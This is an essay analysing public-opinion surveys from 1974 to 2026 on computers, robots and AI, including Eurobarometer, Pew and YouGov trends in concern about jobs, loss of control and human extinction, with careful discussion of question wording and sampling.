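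In the spring of 1974, La Porte and Metlay questioned 472 of their original 980 respondents again, along with 316 new ones. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) reports that the rating of data banks fell from −0.79 in the first sample to −1.38 among the new respondents. In simple random samples, a difference of about 0.4 would have been enough to rule out chance, even if answers had been spread as widely as a seven-point scale allows. The Watergate scandal, which filled the news between the two surveys, may have made people more suspicious of official files.

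Yet in 1974, 73% of the same public said that computers had made life better, and 15% said that they had made it worse. The survey also asked whether more technology would help or hinder the solution of ten social problems. The privacy of personal records was the only one for which more people expected harm (42%) than help (32%). If the survey had asked only about computers in general, it would not have shown this opposition. Californians would have looked hostile to computers if it had asked only about data banks.

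Individual opinions were less settled than they appear from the totals. La Porte and Metlay called attitudes highly stable, partly because an average of 61% of those interviewed twice rated their support for a future technology within one point of their earlier answer. But on the seven-point scale they used, two answers picked at random would fall that close together 39% of the time, and more often if most people's answers clustered in one part of the scale. More than half of the original sample also did not take part again, so the figure does not cover their opinions.

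### From public concern to the Privacy Act

Worries about computer records led to legislation. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems (1973), which advised the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, recommended safeguards for personal data, including a legal code of fair information practice with civil and criminal penalties for breaking it (Ware, 1973, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*). The Privacy Act became law at the end of 1974 and set rules for the records that federal agencies keep about individuals.

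It is harder to show that surveys had any influence. In the letter accompanying its report, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems praised the Secretary and his predecessor for responding to "public concern". Officials could have learned of that concern from polls, but also from letters, newspapers or their own committee hearings. A passage in the congressional debates where a member relied on one of these surveys would be better evidence than a general reference to public concern.

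La Porte and Metlay argued in February 1973 that politicians could win public approval by curbing data banks, and Congress passed its law the following year. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence that anyone acted on their argument. The law also addressed only some of the concerns people had described to interviewers. It restricted what federal agencies could do with records, but Californians had been at least as distrustful of business leaders, and it did not address machines that might act by themselves.

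According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a 1972 poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists a more direct question, about the risk of a "takeover" by AI. They were roughly divided over whether it was negligible or substantial. Most people who heard the Canadian statement about computers taking over personal lives had probably met computers only on paper. In that survey, 72% said that computer-printed items, most often bills, came into their homes, and only 13% reported direct contact with a computer. The 28% who agreed with the statement may have been thinking of companies that billed them by computer, such as the electricity company, rather than of machines taking control.

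For the same reason, the 28% cannot be a baseline for today's fear of AI. Even if a pollster repeated the old statement word for word, "computers" would now include smartphones. The early surveys are better evidence that people were uneasy about control before modern AI than of how strong that unease was compared with today's.

### The gap after 1983

In 1983 Morrison published a survey from Australia, where people worried that computers would take away jobs, dehumanise society and control their lives. Morrison compared the results with Lee's American survey and suggested that attitudes might have changed. Because the surveys differed in both country and date, the comparison can't show whether Australians had become more fearful or had always been more fearful than Americans.

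Academic researchers were meanwhile developing more careful measures, but often tested them on people who were easy to reach. In *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, Wagman (1983) introduced a "Cybernetics Attitude Scale" and tried it on 121 undergraduates. Researchers can use such a sample to check whether the statements on a scale belong together, but not to estimate how many adults are afraid.

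Pollsters who did reach the wider public mostly asked about topics other than losing control over machines. A Harris poll reported in 1980 covered computers and privacy. From 1983 to 2003, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) repeatedly asked whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, which gave researchers two decades of comparable answers on that question.

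The Canadian results allow a rough estimate of how well worry about jobs can stand in for fear of losing control. The loadings on the loss-of-control group were 0.62 for unemployment and 0.56 for computers taking over personal lives. If the two answers had nothing else in common, the correlation between them would be the product of the loadings, about 0.35. Squaring that shows that answers about jobs would account for only about 12% of the variation in answers about computers taking over. Even this estimate assumes that the pattern among Canadians in 1971 also held for Americans in the following decades. The NSF series therefore cannot be used to determine whether the fear of losing control grew or faded as computers spread to offices and homes.

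## What the Eurobarometer shows about robots and AI in Europe

The European Commission began asking the public about robots in 2012, and its surveys avoid several weaknesses of the early computer polls. Interviewers for Eurobarometer, the Commission's polling programme, questioned people face to face in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Each survey used a new probability sample of people aged 15 and over in every member state, usually about 1,000 per country.

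Interviewers began by reading out a description of a robot as a machine that can help people with everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction". The examples were a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner, and a machine for dangerous work such as search and rescue. All of these are helpful, so the description may have made people more favourable to robots. That would not distort the trend as long as the description stayed the same.

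The survey asked whether people had a positive or negative view of robots in general. It also asked whether they agreed with several statements, including that robots are good for society because they help people, are necessary for jobs too hard or dangerous for humans, steal people's jobs, and need careful management. People also rated how comfortable they would be with a robot assisting them at work or operating on them. The 2014 and 2017 surveys added questions about comfort with robots caring for elderly or infirm people and with travelling in a driverless car. Patients and passengers hand control to a machine, so these ratings come close to measuring the everyday fear of losing control, but people may just as well be thinking of a botched operation or a crash.

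### How far approval fell

Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed 80,396 of these interviews from 27 countries. They left out Croatia, which did not join the EU until 2013. To measure general appraisal, they combined the overall view of robots with the statements that robots are good for society and necessary for hard or dangerous work. Each of the three answers scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 9, with higher totals more favourable. The scale leaves out the statements on jobs and careful management. A low score indicates general concern about robots, not fear of losing control over them.

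Scores can be compared between countries and years only if the scale works the same way in all of them. If Danes and Greeks thought equally well of robots, but Greeks were more reluctant to call any machine "necessary", the Greek total would be lower. Researchers therefore test for *measurement invariance*, which means that each answer is related to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. Gnambs and Appel found that this was approximately true across the countries and years.

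| Average score, from 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | Change over the period (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General appraisal of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 | −0.21 |
| Comfort with a robot assisting at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 | −0.30 |
| Comfort with an operation by a robot | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 | +0.09 |
| Comfort with robots helping elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 | −0.03 |
| Comfort with travel in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 | +0.05 |

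The standard deviation of individual appraisals was 1.89 in 2012 and 1.96 in 2017, or about 1.93 on average. The standardised difference is therefore

d = (5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93 ≈ −0.21

With nearly 27,000 interviews in each year, chance could account for a difference of only about 0.04 points, so the fall of 0.41 is real. But it is small, equivalent to 41 people in every 100 moving one step down on one of the three questions, and the 2017 average was still above the scale's midpoint of 4.5. Gnambs and Appel nevertheless call the trend marked. They point out that field studies designed to change people's attitudes produce an average d of about 0.22, whereas this change happened without any such intervention.

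Changes in who took part do not explain the fall. After adjusting for sex, age, education and employment, Gnambs and Appel estimated the fall at 0.44 points, slightly more than the unadjusted figure.

Europeans' average comfort with a robot assisting at work fell by 0.92 points, from mildly comfortable to mildly uncomfortable, and 0.83 points of that drop came after 2014. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news about robots replacing workers may be responsible. The answers about jobs offer little support for this, because the share of Europeans who agreed that robots steal jobs barely rose, from about 70% in both 2012 and 2014 to 72% in 2017. However, people who already agreed may have come to feel more strongly, which this share would not show.

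Gnambs and Appel also suggest, more broadly, that people are drawn to a technology's benefits while it is remote and give more weight to its drawbacks as it comes closer. This could explain the drop in comfort with robots at work. But people became slightly more comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery over the same years, even though both were also coming closer.

The other questions in the survey may also have affected the answers. The 2017 survey covered digital technology more widely, including its effects on the economy and whether people trusted stories on social networks, according to Participation Pool's *Eurobarometer "Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life"* (2017). Such questions could have made people warier before they reached the ones about robots, though this would not explain why they became no warier of robotic surgery.

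### Differences between people and between countries

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in general appraisal of robots, so knowing where someone lives is little help in guessing their opinion. In 2017, the national averages had a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 1.96 for individuals, which gives variances of 0.18 and 3.84.

National averages still differ widely. Danes averaged 6.80 and Greeks 4.95, a gap more than four times as large as the EU-wide fall over five years. Attitudes also declined most in some of the most favourable countries, by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, while they hardly changed in Italy and Portugal.

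Men were more favourable than women (d = 0.21), a gap about as large as the five-year fall. People with three more years of education were 0.19 more favourable. Blue-collar workers were 0.08 less favourable than white-collar workers, and people without paid work 0.07 less. These occupational differences are smaller than one might expect if people judged robots mainly by the threat to their own jobs.

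The gap is larger than these averages among people who dislike robots. Gnambs and Appel found that, at the 25th percentile of attitude scores, people without paid work were 0.18 less favourable than white-collar workers. At the 75th percentile, the two groups did not differ. Having a job therefore seems to matter for whether people are hostile to robots, but not for whether they are enthusiastic.

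Age made almost no difference to people's general appraisal of robots once Gnambs and Appel had adjusted for the other characteristics. But comfort with robots that look after elderly people fell by 0.18 points for each decade of age, so a 75-year-old would score about 0.9 points lower than a 25-year-old, although the older person is much more likely to need the help.

Countries with older populations were more favourable to robots, perhaps because they are short of carers. Gnambs and Appel report an effect size (d) of 0.22 for each 2.5-percentage-point increase in the share of people over 65, but their regression coefficients imply only about half that. They also tested six national characteristics on just 27 countries, so a different set of countries could easily give a different result.

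In 2014, 82% of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 60% of those without, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. *Robot Acceptance at Work* (2019), an analysis of the 2012 and 2014 surveys, also found that people with experience of robots were more accepting of them in the workplace, and that individual characteristics explained acceptance better than national ones. People who like robots are more likely to buy one or to take a job that involves them, so these findings do not show that using a robot changes people's minds.

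### When "robots" became "robots and artificial intelligence"

Gnambs and Appel describe their three general questions as being about robots. In 2014 the statement on careful management was about robots alone, according to Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of Commission slides. By 2017 it began "Robots and artificial intelligence", according to Zhang and Dafoe (2019), who repeated it in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Innovators Magazine also reports that the 2017 question on benefits to society covered both robots and AI, and Zhang and Dafoe describe the question on people's general view in the same way. At least two of the three questions in the appraisal scale therefore seem to have changed subject between the 2014 and 2017 surveys.

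If Europeans liked AI less than robots, the new wording would have lowered the average even if nobody had changed their mind. If they liked AI more, it would have hidden part of a real fall. The invariance check can detect a change that affects one of the three answers more than the others, but if the added words lowered all three equally, it could not distinguish that effect from a real change in attitude.

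Of the 0.41-point fall, 0.19 points came between 2012 and 2014, when the questions were still about robots alone. That part (d of about −0.10) is the firmest evidence that Europeans came to view robots less favourably. The rest may reflect a lower opinion of robots, of AI, or of both.

Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of the wording, but only on the statement that the technology needs careful management. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov, showing each person a randomly chosen version of the statement about AI and robots, AI alone or robots alone. The differences in agreement were too small to distinguish from zero, though with about 667 people per version, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 4 points. More importantly, nearly everyone agreed with the statement whichever version they saw, so it is poorly suited to detecting a dislike of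 AI. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the wording doesn't affect answers on the appraisal scale.

### Does "careful management" express fear?

The statement in the series that comes closest to the subject of control is that robots and AI require careful management. The Commission used it again in *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people interviewed in April and May 2024.

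| Share of Europeans who agree | 2012 (robots) | 2014 (robots) | 2017 (robots and AI) | 2024 (robots and AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They require careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| They are good for society because they help people | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| They steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |

The United Kingdom's departure from the EU between the 2017 and 2024 surveys also affects the comparison, but the direction is clear. Fewer people thought robots and AI were good for society, and fewer thought they needed careful management. If agreement on the need for careful management were mainly a sign of fear, it should have risen as opinion became less favourable. The share who disagreed that it was needed rose from 7% to 12%, so the 2024 drop in agreement was not due to indecision.

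The pattern across countries also suggests that support for careful management reflects something other than fear. In 2024, agreement was highest in Finland (97%), Sweden (95%), and Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands (94% each). Denmark, Finland and Sweden were also the most favourable to robots and AI in the workplace. In Portugal, where only 48% were favourable, 77% wanted careful management. Across the EU, managers and people with more education were more likely than others both to agree and to call robots and AI good for society.

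Agreement therefore seems closer to common sense than to alarm. A person can think that medicines, power stations and cars require careful management without being afraid of them. People who know more about a technology may also have a clearer idea of what could go wrong and what managing it would involve. Agreement bias is a less convincing explanation for the national pattern. Finns and Swedes would have to be unusually inclined to agree with interviewers, yet only 32% of Finns agreed with another statement in the same list, that robots and AI can be used to make accurate decisions at work.

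Some of those who agree are surely frightened, but we can't tell which ones from their answers. In the American survey, 82% agreed with the statement. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person today. Thirty-four percent of respondents thought such machines would be bad for humanity, including 12% who thought the result would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Even if all of that 34% wanted careful management, more than half of those who agreed with the statement did not expect harm from such machines.

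The American figure of 82% is lower than the 88% in Europe the year before, but much of the gap comes from people who took no side, about 12% in the United States and 5% in Europe. Among those who took a side, 93% agreed in both places. The Americans also answered online, where it may be easier to choose "don't know" than in front of an interviewer. Zhang and Dafoe's result is therefore good evidence that the statement is about as popular in the United States as in Europe, but agreement with it is no better a measure of fear there than in Europe.

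Officials have read more into the answers than the questions support. The European Commission's press release *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) described the 84% as people who wanted careful management in order to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work. The survey statement didn't mention privacy, transparency or the workplace. The same release reported majority support for using robots and AI to make decisions at work, but the 53% had agreed that robots and AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions. Someone could believe that and still want a person to decide.

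### The surveys since 2017

The series does not provide a simple trend up to the age of chatbots. The Commission polled 27,498 people about digital life in December 2019, but the 2024 report compares its robot results with those from 2017. By 2024 the Commission had changed the question again. Respondents now heard a new description of robots, which included supermarket self-service tills as an example, and judged them only in the workplace. In 2024, 62% viewed the use of robots and AI in the workplace positively, 1 point more than in 2017, but because the question had changed, this may not mean that the earlier decline had stopped.

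The statement about benefits to society kept more of its wording, and agreement fell by another 5 points. This is better evidence that approval continued to decline, although ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and people probably had different things in mind when they heard "artificial intelligence". Europeans also became less worried about jobs. The share who expected robots and AI to destroy more jobs than they create fell from 74% to 66%, and agreement that they steal jobs fell by 6 points. The decline in approval is therefore unlikely to reflect only worry about jobs.

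Opinion of digital technology in general also fell between 2017 and 2024. The share of people who thought its impact on the economy was positive fell from 75% to 62%. Positive views of its impact on society fell by 8 points, and of its impact on people's quality of life by 5. Just before these questions, the 2024 interviewers read out a definition of AI that mentioned the monitoring and evaluation of workers. The 2017 survey did not include that definition, so the size of these falls is uncertain.

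In a more recent survey, from February and March 2026, 80% of Europeans agreed that AI development should be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints, according to the European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 15% chose the alternative, which was to allow development with as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. The question is more demanding than the one on careful management because it mentions a drawback of regulation, but it doesn't define "safety". When the same survey asked what kept people from using AI, they mentioned privacy (39%), inaccurate information (36%), and ethical issues or misuse (32%), all of which can be problems even when someone fully controls the system.

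### The questions about control that are missing

The Eurobarometer surveys on robots and on AI at work never asked people whether they feared that machines would act against human wishes, whether they expected to be able to switch such machines off, or whether they thought AI might take power from humans or threaten human survival. The surveys therefore cannot show whether fear of losing control over machines has grown or declined.

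The 2024 survey did measure resistance to automated decisions about workers well. Among Europeans, 78% had a negative view of using digital technologies to fire workers automatically, including 54% whose view was very negative, and 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work. The practice seems uncommon so far. In a 2026 Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized companies, only 2% fully automated their decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

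People who object to automatic dismissal may fear a machine's mistakes, or may think that someone who loses a job deserves a human explanation. The objection was strongest in countries where robots were popular. About 95% of respondents in Sweden, 94% in Denmark and 93% in Finland viewed automatic firing negatively, while 33% in Poland viewed it positively. General approval of robots therefore does not reliably indicate how much Europeans want a human to make the final decision.

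## American trends in concern about automation and AI

In May 2017, two months after the Eurobarometer interviews, Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults about machines that take over human tasks. Some of its questions addressed the fear of losing control much more directly than any in the European series. Nearly six in ten Americans said they would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. About seven in ten of those gave a lack of trust, a fear of losing control or a general worry about safety as a reason.

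That is roughly 40% of all adults. The share who mentioned losing control is probably much lower, because Pew's figure combines three reasons. The reasons are also hard to tell apart. Someone who wants to stay in control of the car may expect the software to fail, or may just dislike being a passenger.

Pew also found that 87% favoured requiring every driverless vehicle to have a human in the driver's seat who could take control in an emergency, including 53% who favoured it strongly. Even if everyone who refused to ride supported the rule, at least two-thirds of everyone else must have supported it too, so many supporters were not put off by the technology. Wanting a human backup is a sensible precaution, much like the "careful management" that most Europeans wanted, and is weak evidence of fear.

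Human supervision did less to reassure people about other machines. 48% said they would feel better about a robot carer if a human operator could monitor it remotely at all times, and 57% would feel better about a hiring program that only screened candidates before an interview. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 87%, because it is easier to support a rule than to feel reassured. But many people seem to have objected to robot carers for reasons other than control. For example, 64% expected such robots to leave older people more isolated.

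### One step up, then a plateau

Since 2021, Pew has asked every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. This broader question measures general concern. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
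|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase, 14 points, came between December 2022 and August 2023. The four readings since then are within 2 points of each other and show no sign of a trend. Pew surveyed 5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, so a difference of less than about 2.3 points between those two years could be due to chance.

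Pew changed its surveys in two ways, but neither explains the sudden rise in concern. In 2021 the question began by describing AI programs as designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew had dropped this description by December 2022, so the surveys just before and after the rise used the same wording. Pew also added some telephone interviews after June 2024, by which time concern had levelled off.

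The rise may not mean that people became more worried, because the question asks them to weigh concern against excitement. Someone whose excitement wore off could move into the "more concerned" group without worrying any more than before. Worry could also have deepened during the plateau since 2023 without changing the total, because people who were already more concerned than excited had no stronger answer to give.

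Asking people to compare their concern with their excitement also affects how many are counted as concerned. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern on its own in March 2026, 80% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Many of them would presumably have told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited.

### Other measures of general concern

Other pollsters have found more movement since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on a survey series with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. These changes would be too large to attribute to chance even if each survey had reached only 1,000 people.

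YouGov asks whether the effects of AI on society will be positive or negative. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and was 46% in April 2026. In Pew's series, concern was almost the same in August 2024 and June 2025.

The results may differ because Pew asks about feelings, while Gallup and YouGov ask people to judge effects. Someone who found AI useful at work in 2025 might have come to view its effects more favorably while remaining uneasy about it. The samples also differ, so we can't be sure that wording is the cause. Either way, the plateau in Pew's series doesn't prove that every kind of general concern has stayed level.

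In 1987, the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked what would happen if scientists were able to develop computers with AI, and 39% of respondents expected more harm than good while 20% expected more good than harm. *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (Monmouth University Polling Institute, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 1,005 adults that repeated the question. Forty-two percent expected more harm, 11% expected more good, and 43% expected equal amounts. When Monmouth asked again in January 2023, 41% expected more harm and 9% expected more good.

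The pessimistic share therefore hardly changed in 36 years, while the optimistic share halved. Monmouth's series ends too early to show whether modern AI has made Americans more pessimistic. Its last reading came only a month after Pew's survey of December 2022, before most or all of the jump in Pew's series, so the two series are consistent.

American workers' worry about losing their own jobs to AI has been steady. YouGov found that 35% were concerned that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours or pay in July 2023, and the figure stayed between 34% and 36% in four later surveys, the last in April 2026. Workers' expectations about jobs in their industry have changed much more. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of those jobs fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. YouGov asked these questions only of employed people, roughly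 500 in a typical survey, but the 17-point fall is far too large to be due to chance.

Pew found that the share of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only 1 point over the same period. This suggests that people can become more pessimistic about one consequence of AI without changing their answer about AI as a whole.

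### Worry that AI will end the human race

Worry about human extinction from AI has followed a different course from Pew's measure of general concern. In April 2023, YouGov first asked a very large sample of people how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). The November 2023 figure (YouGov, 2023) and all later figures come from much smaller samples. The trade publication MarketingProfs reported the December 2024 figure, which came from a YouGov survey.

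| Date of survey | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

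The share of people concerned fell by about 10 points and then returned almost to its starting level. The 7-point drop between November 2023 and December 2024 is larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 5 points if weighting added as much error as in YouGov's later surveys. The 6-point rise between March and June 2025 is less certain, because it exceeds its margin of about 5.5 points by so little that rounding could account for the excess.

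Combining surveys makes the trend clearer. The two lowest readings average 36.5% and the two most recent average 44%. This 7.5-point rise is well above the margin of error of about 4 points for samples of that combined size, so the recovery is probably real, at least among the kind of people who join YouGov's panel.

Some polls in the series sampled all adults and others only adult citizens, but the difference probably matters little. YouGov used both kinds of sample in April 2023 and got 46% each time.

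Question order is a bigger problem. In March 2025, YouGov asked about extinction soon after a list of 15 possible harms from AI. Rating deepfakes and the loss of privacy first might have made human extinction seem far-fetched, which could help explain the low figure. But the list alone can't account for the dip, because YouGov also showed people a selection from it before the extinction question in April 2026, and the figure was 8 points higher.

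The question order in the 2026 survey may instead have raised reported concern about extinction. The extinction question was the last of the 30 published, right after one about whether people would rather trust military leaders or AI systems with decisions about deadly force. Some respondents may therefore have already been thinking about machines killing people. YouGov did not publish 103 questions from the 2025 survey and 55 from the 2026 survey, and any of these might also have influenced the answers.

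The share of people who were unsure also rose, from 13% in the first survey of April 2023 to 15% in March 2025 and 18% in April 2026. Among people who took a side, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026. Leaving out the undecided makes the dip and recovery slightly larger.

The recovery in extinction worry does not seem to come from a growing belief in superhuman AI. The share of YouGov's respondents who thought AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54% in April 2026, even though extinction worry rose. The fall barely exceeds the margin of error, but a rise would have fit better with the idea that people were more worried because they expected more capable machines. Some may instead be thinking of what people will do with AI.

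YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, which was too late to show whether this worry jumped that year along with general concern. The best earlier evidence is a 2015 Monmouth poll, in which 44% of respondents were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 30% had never heard the term.

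Monmouth's 44% is close to YouGov's 46%, but the two can't form a single series. Monmouth asked by telephone about a possible risk, whereas YouGov asked online about AI actually ending the human race. Small changes in the subject of the question can also matter, as 41% were concerned when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race rather than AI. Monmouth's poll is still good evidence that many Americans would express this worry years before they could talk to a chatbot.

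### Questions closer to losing control

One item in YouGov's list of harms is directly about control, unlike Pew's yearly question and YouGov's question about extinction. The share of respondents who were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" rose from 47% in March 2025 to 57% in April 2026. The margin of error for this 10-point rise is about 6 points, allowing for weighting and for the smaller number of people who rated the item in 2026.

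The total share who were concerned barely changed, from 79% in 2025 to 80% in 2026. People who were already concerned seem to have become more so, a change that Pew's question would not measure. But the rise in the share who were very concerned was one of the two largest among 15 items, and the largest changes in a long list tend to be partly due to chance. The average rise across the items was 4 points, so part of the increase probably reflects a broader change in mood.

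The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs the AIMS survey, which asks whether robots and AI may be harmful to various groups of people. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* compares the answers of 1,232 adults questioned in November and December 2021 with those of 1,169 questioned in April and May 2023.

| Robots/AIs may be harmful to… | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2023 |
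|---|---|---|
| future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

All three increases are too large to be due to chance, and they are consistent with the jump in Pew's series. The largest was in the share who expected harm to themselves. None of the statements specifies how the harm would happen, so agreement with them could reflect worry about misuse or jobs as much as fear of losing control.

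A supplementary AIMS survey of 1,099 adults in mid-2023 used more direct questions. It found that 57.2% agreed that "humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems", so about 43% of those who gave an opinion doubted it. It also found that 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Agreement bias would inflate both figures, so the true share who doubt human control may be higher than 43%, and the share who expect extinction may be lower than 48%. The supplement was designed as a one-off, so these answers don't show a trend.

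AIMS also shows clearly that changing the source of a sample can change the results. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, asked the same questions of 1,099 adults from the survey's usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific. The Prolific respondents saw AI as less of a threat, and fewer of them supported a ban on developing AI with feelings (57%, compared with 66% of the panel respondents). That 9-point gap is larger than any of the two-year changes in the table.

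Prolific's respondents were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but adjusting for such differences did not remove the gap. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that researchers would find it hard to correct Prolific results in this way. Rethink Priorities also recruited through Prolific for its April 2023 survey, which found low levels of worry. The survey's questions were probably the main reason for the low figures, but its sample may have contributed.

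### Whether the same people stay worried

Pew's overall figure changed little between 2023 and 2025 because concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 9 points, to 50%, while the share of Democrats rose by 5 points, to 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Both groups include independents who lean towards the party. If the two groups are about the same size, these changes average to a 2-point fall, which matches the change in the total.

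Concern also moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Even if each survey included only 800 people per age group, the margin of error for these changes would be about 5 points before weighting. Gallup also found a rise among adults under 30, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, which makes the increase in that group more convincing.

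Ageing explains some of the fall among people aged 50 to 64. In three years, about a fifth of the group turned 65, and people from a less worried age group took their place. But this turnover could account for only 2 or 3 of the 12 points, so most of the fall must come from people who changed their minds or from differences in who answered the survey.

YouGov's stable total for extinction worry hides a similar split, between the sharp rise among liberals and the flat trend among conservatives.

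These comparisons show only how groups changed. The best evidence on individuals is still the panel study by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. People's two answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64, nearly as strongly as their answers about how often they had used AI in the past month (0.66) and more strongly than their answers about whether they wanted new data centres in their area (0.55).

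To estimate roughly how much switching that allows, suppose that people's views follow a bell curve, that the 40% with the gloomiest views expect a negative impact each time, and that the correlation between the two interviews is 0.64. About a third of those who expected a negative impact in the first interview would then no longer do so in the second, and an equal number of others would have replaced them, leaving the total unchanged. Many of those who switched would have made only a small change, such as from "somewhat negative" to "equal".

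Opinions may be even less settled than this correlation implies, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people interviewed twice. The rest were presumably left out because they were unsure at least once, and unsure people are the least likely to have firm views.

No panel study appears to have asked the same Americans twice about extinction or about losing control of AI. AIMS excludes earlier participants from later surveys, so it cannot show whether individuals change their answers. Pew draws all its respondents from a standing panel, and some members have probably answered the yearly question more than once, but its published trend compares only the overall results for each year.

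The best-supported American trend is a rise in general concern in 2023, which has not reversed in Pew's surveys since. Worry about extinction has fluctuated more, although its latest measured level is close to its first. It is not known whether individuals hold either view steadily over several years.

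## Who fears losing control, and why

In May 2015, the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked a probability sample of 1,541 adults how much they feared robots that decide and act for themselves, robots taking people's jobs, AI in general, and people relying on AI to get work done. Answers ran from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), and the average across the four items was 1.93. When respondents were grouped by how similar their answers were, 26% fell into the two most fearful groups.

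Only the first item is clearly about machines acting beyond human direction. But people answered all four items so similarly (correlations between 0.68 and 0.85) that the scale treats them as a single fear. Some of this similarity may come from the format, since people tend to give similar answers to items in one list with the same answer options. Either way, the scale can't separate fear of losing control from worry about jobs.

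The size of the fearful group also depends on the definition. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017) describes an analysis of the same survey in which the sociologist Paul McClure counted more than a third of respondents as "technophobes". His definition also covered fear of technology that people don't understand.

| Chapman survey, 2015 | Average fear (1 to 4) | Comparison group | Average fear (1 to 4) | Difference (d) |
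|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school education | 2.06 | Bachelor's degree or higher | 1.75 | 0.36 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 2.04 | $50,000 or more | 1.85 | 0.21 |
| Women | 1.99 | Men | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| Unemployed | 1.98 | Employed | 1.89 | 0.10 |

The difference by employment was small enough to be due to chance. Age correlated only weakly with fear (0.05). Together, these five characteristics accounted for 2.6% of the variation in people's answers, so knowing all of them would help little in guessing how afraid someone was.

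People who feared robots and AI were also more likely to fear drones (a correlation of 0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23). Loneliness has little to do with machines, so a general tendency to worry, or to choose high ratings, probably explains part of these correlations. McClure argued that technophobes are "not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people", and the results for education support him. People with less education were more afraid of robots and AI, but education had almost no correlation with fear of drones or unemployment.

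### Sex, education and age

Women around the world are warier of AI than men are, according to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's report on their 2018 American survey. The gender gap in the Chapman data is about as large as the one Gnambs and Appel found in Europe.

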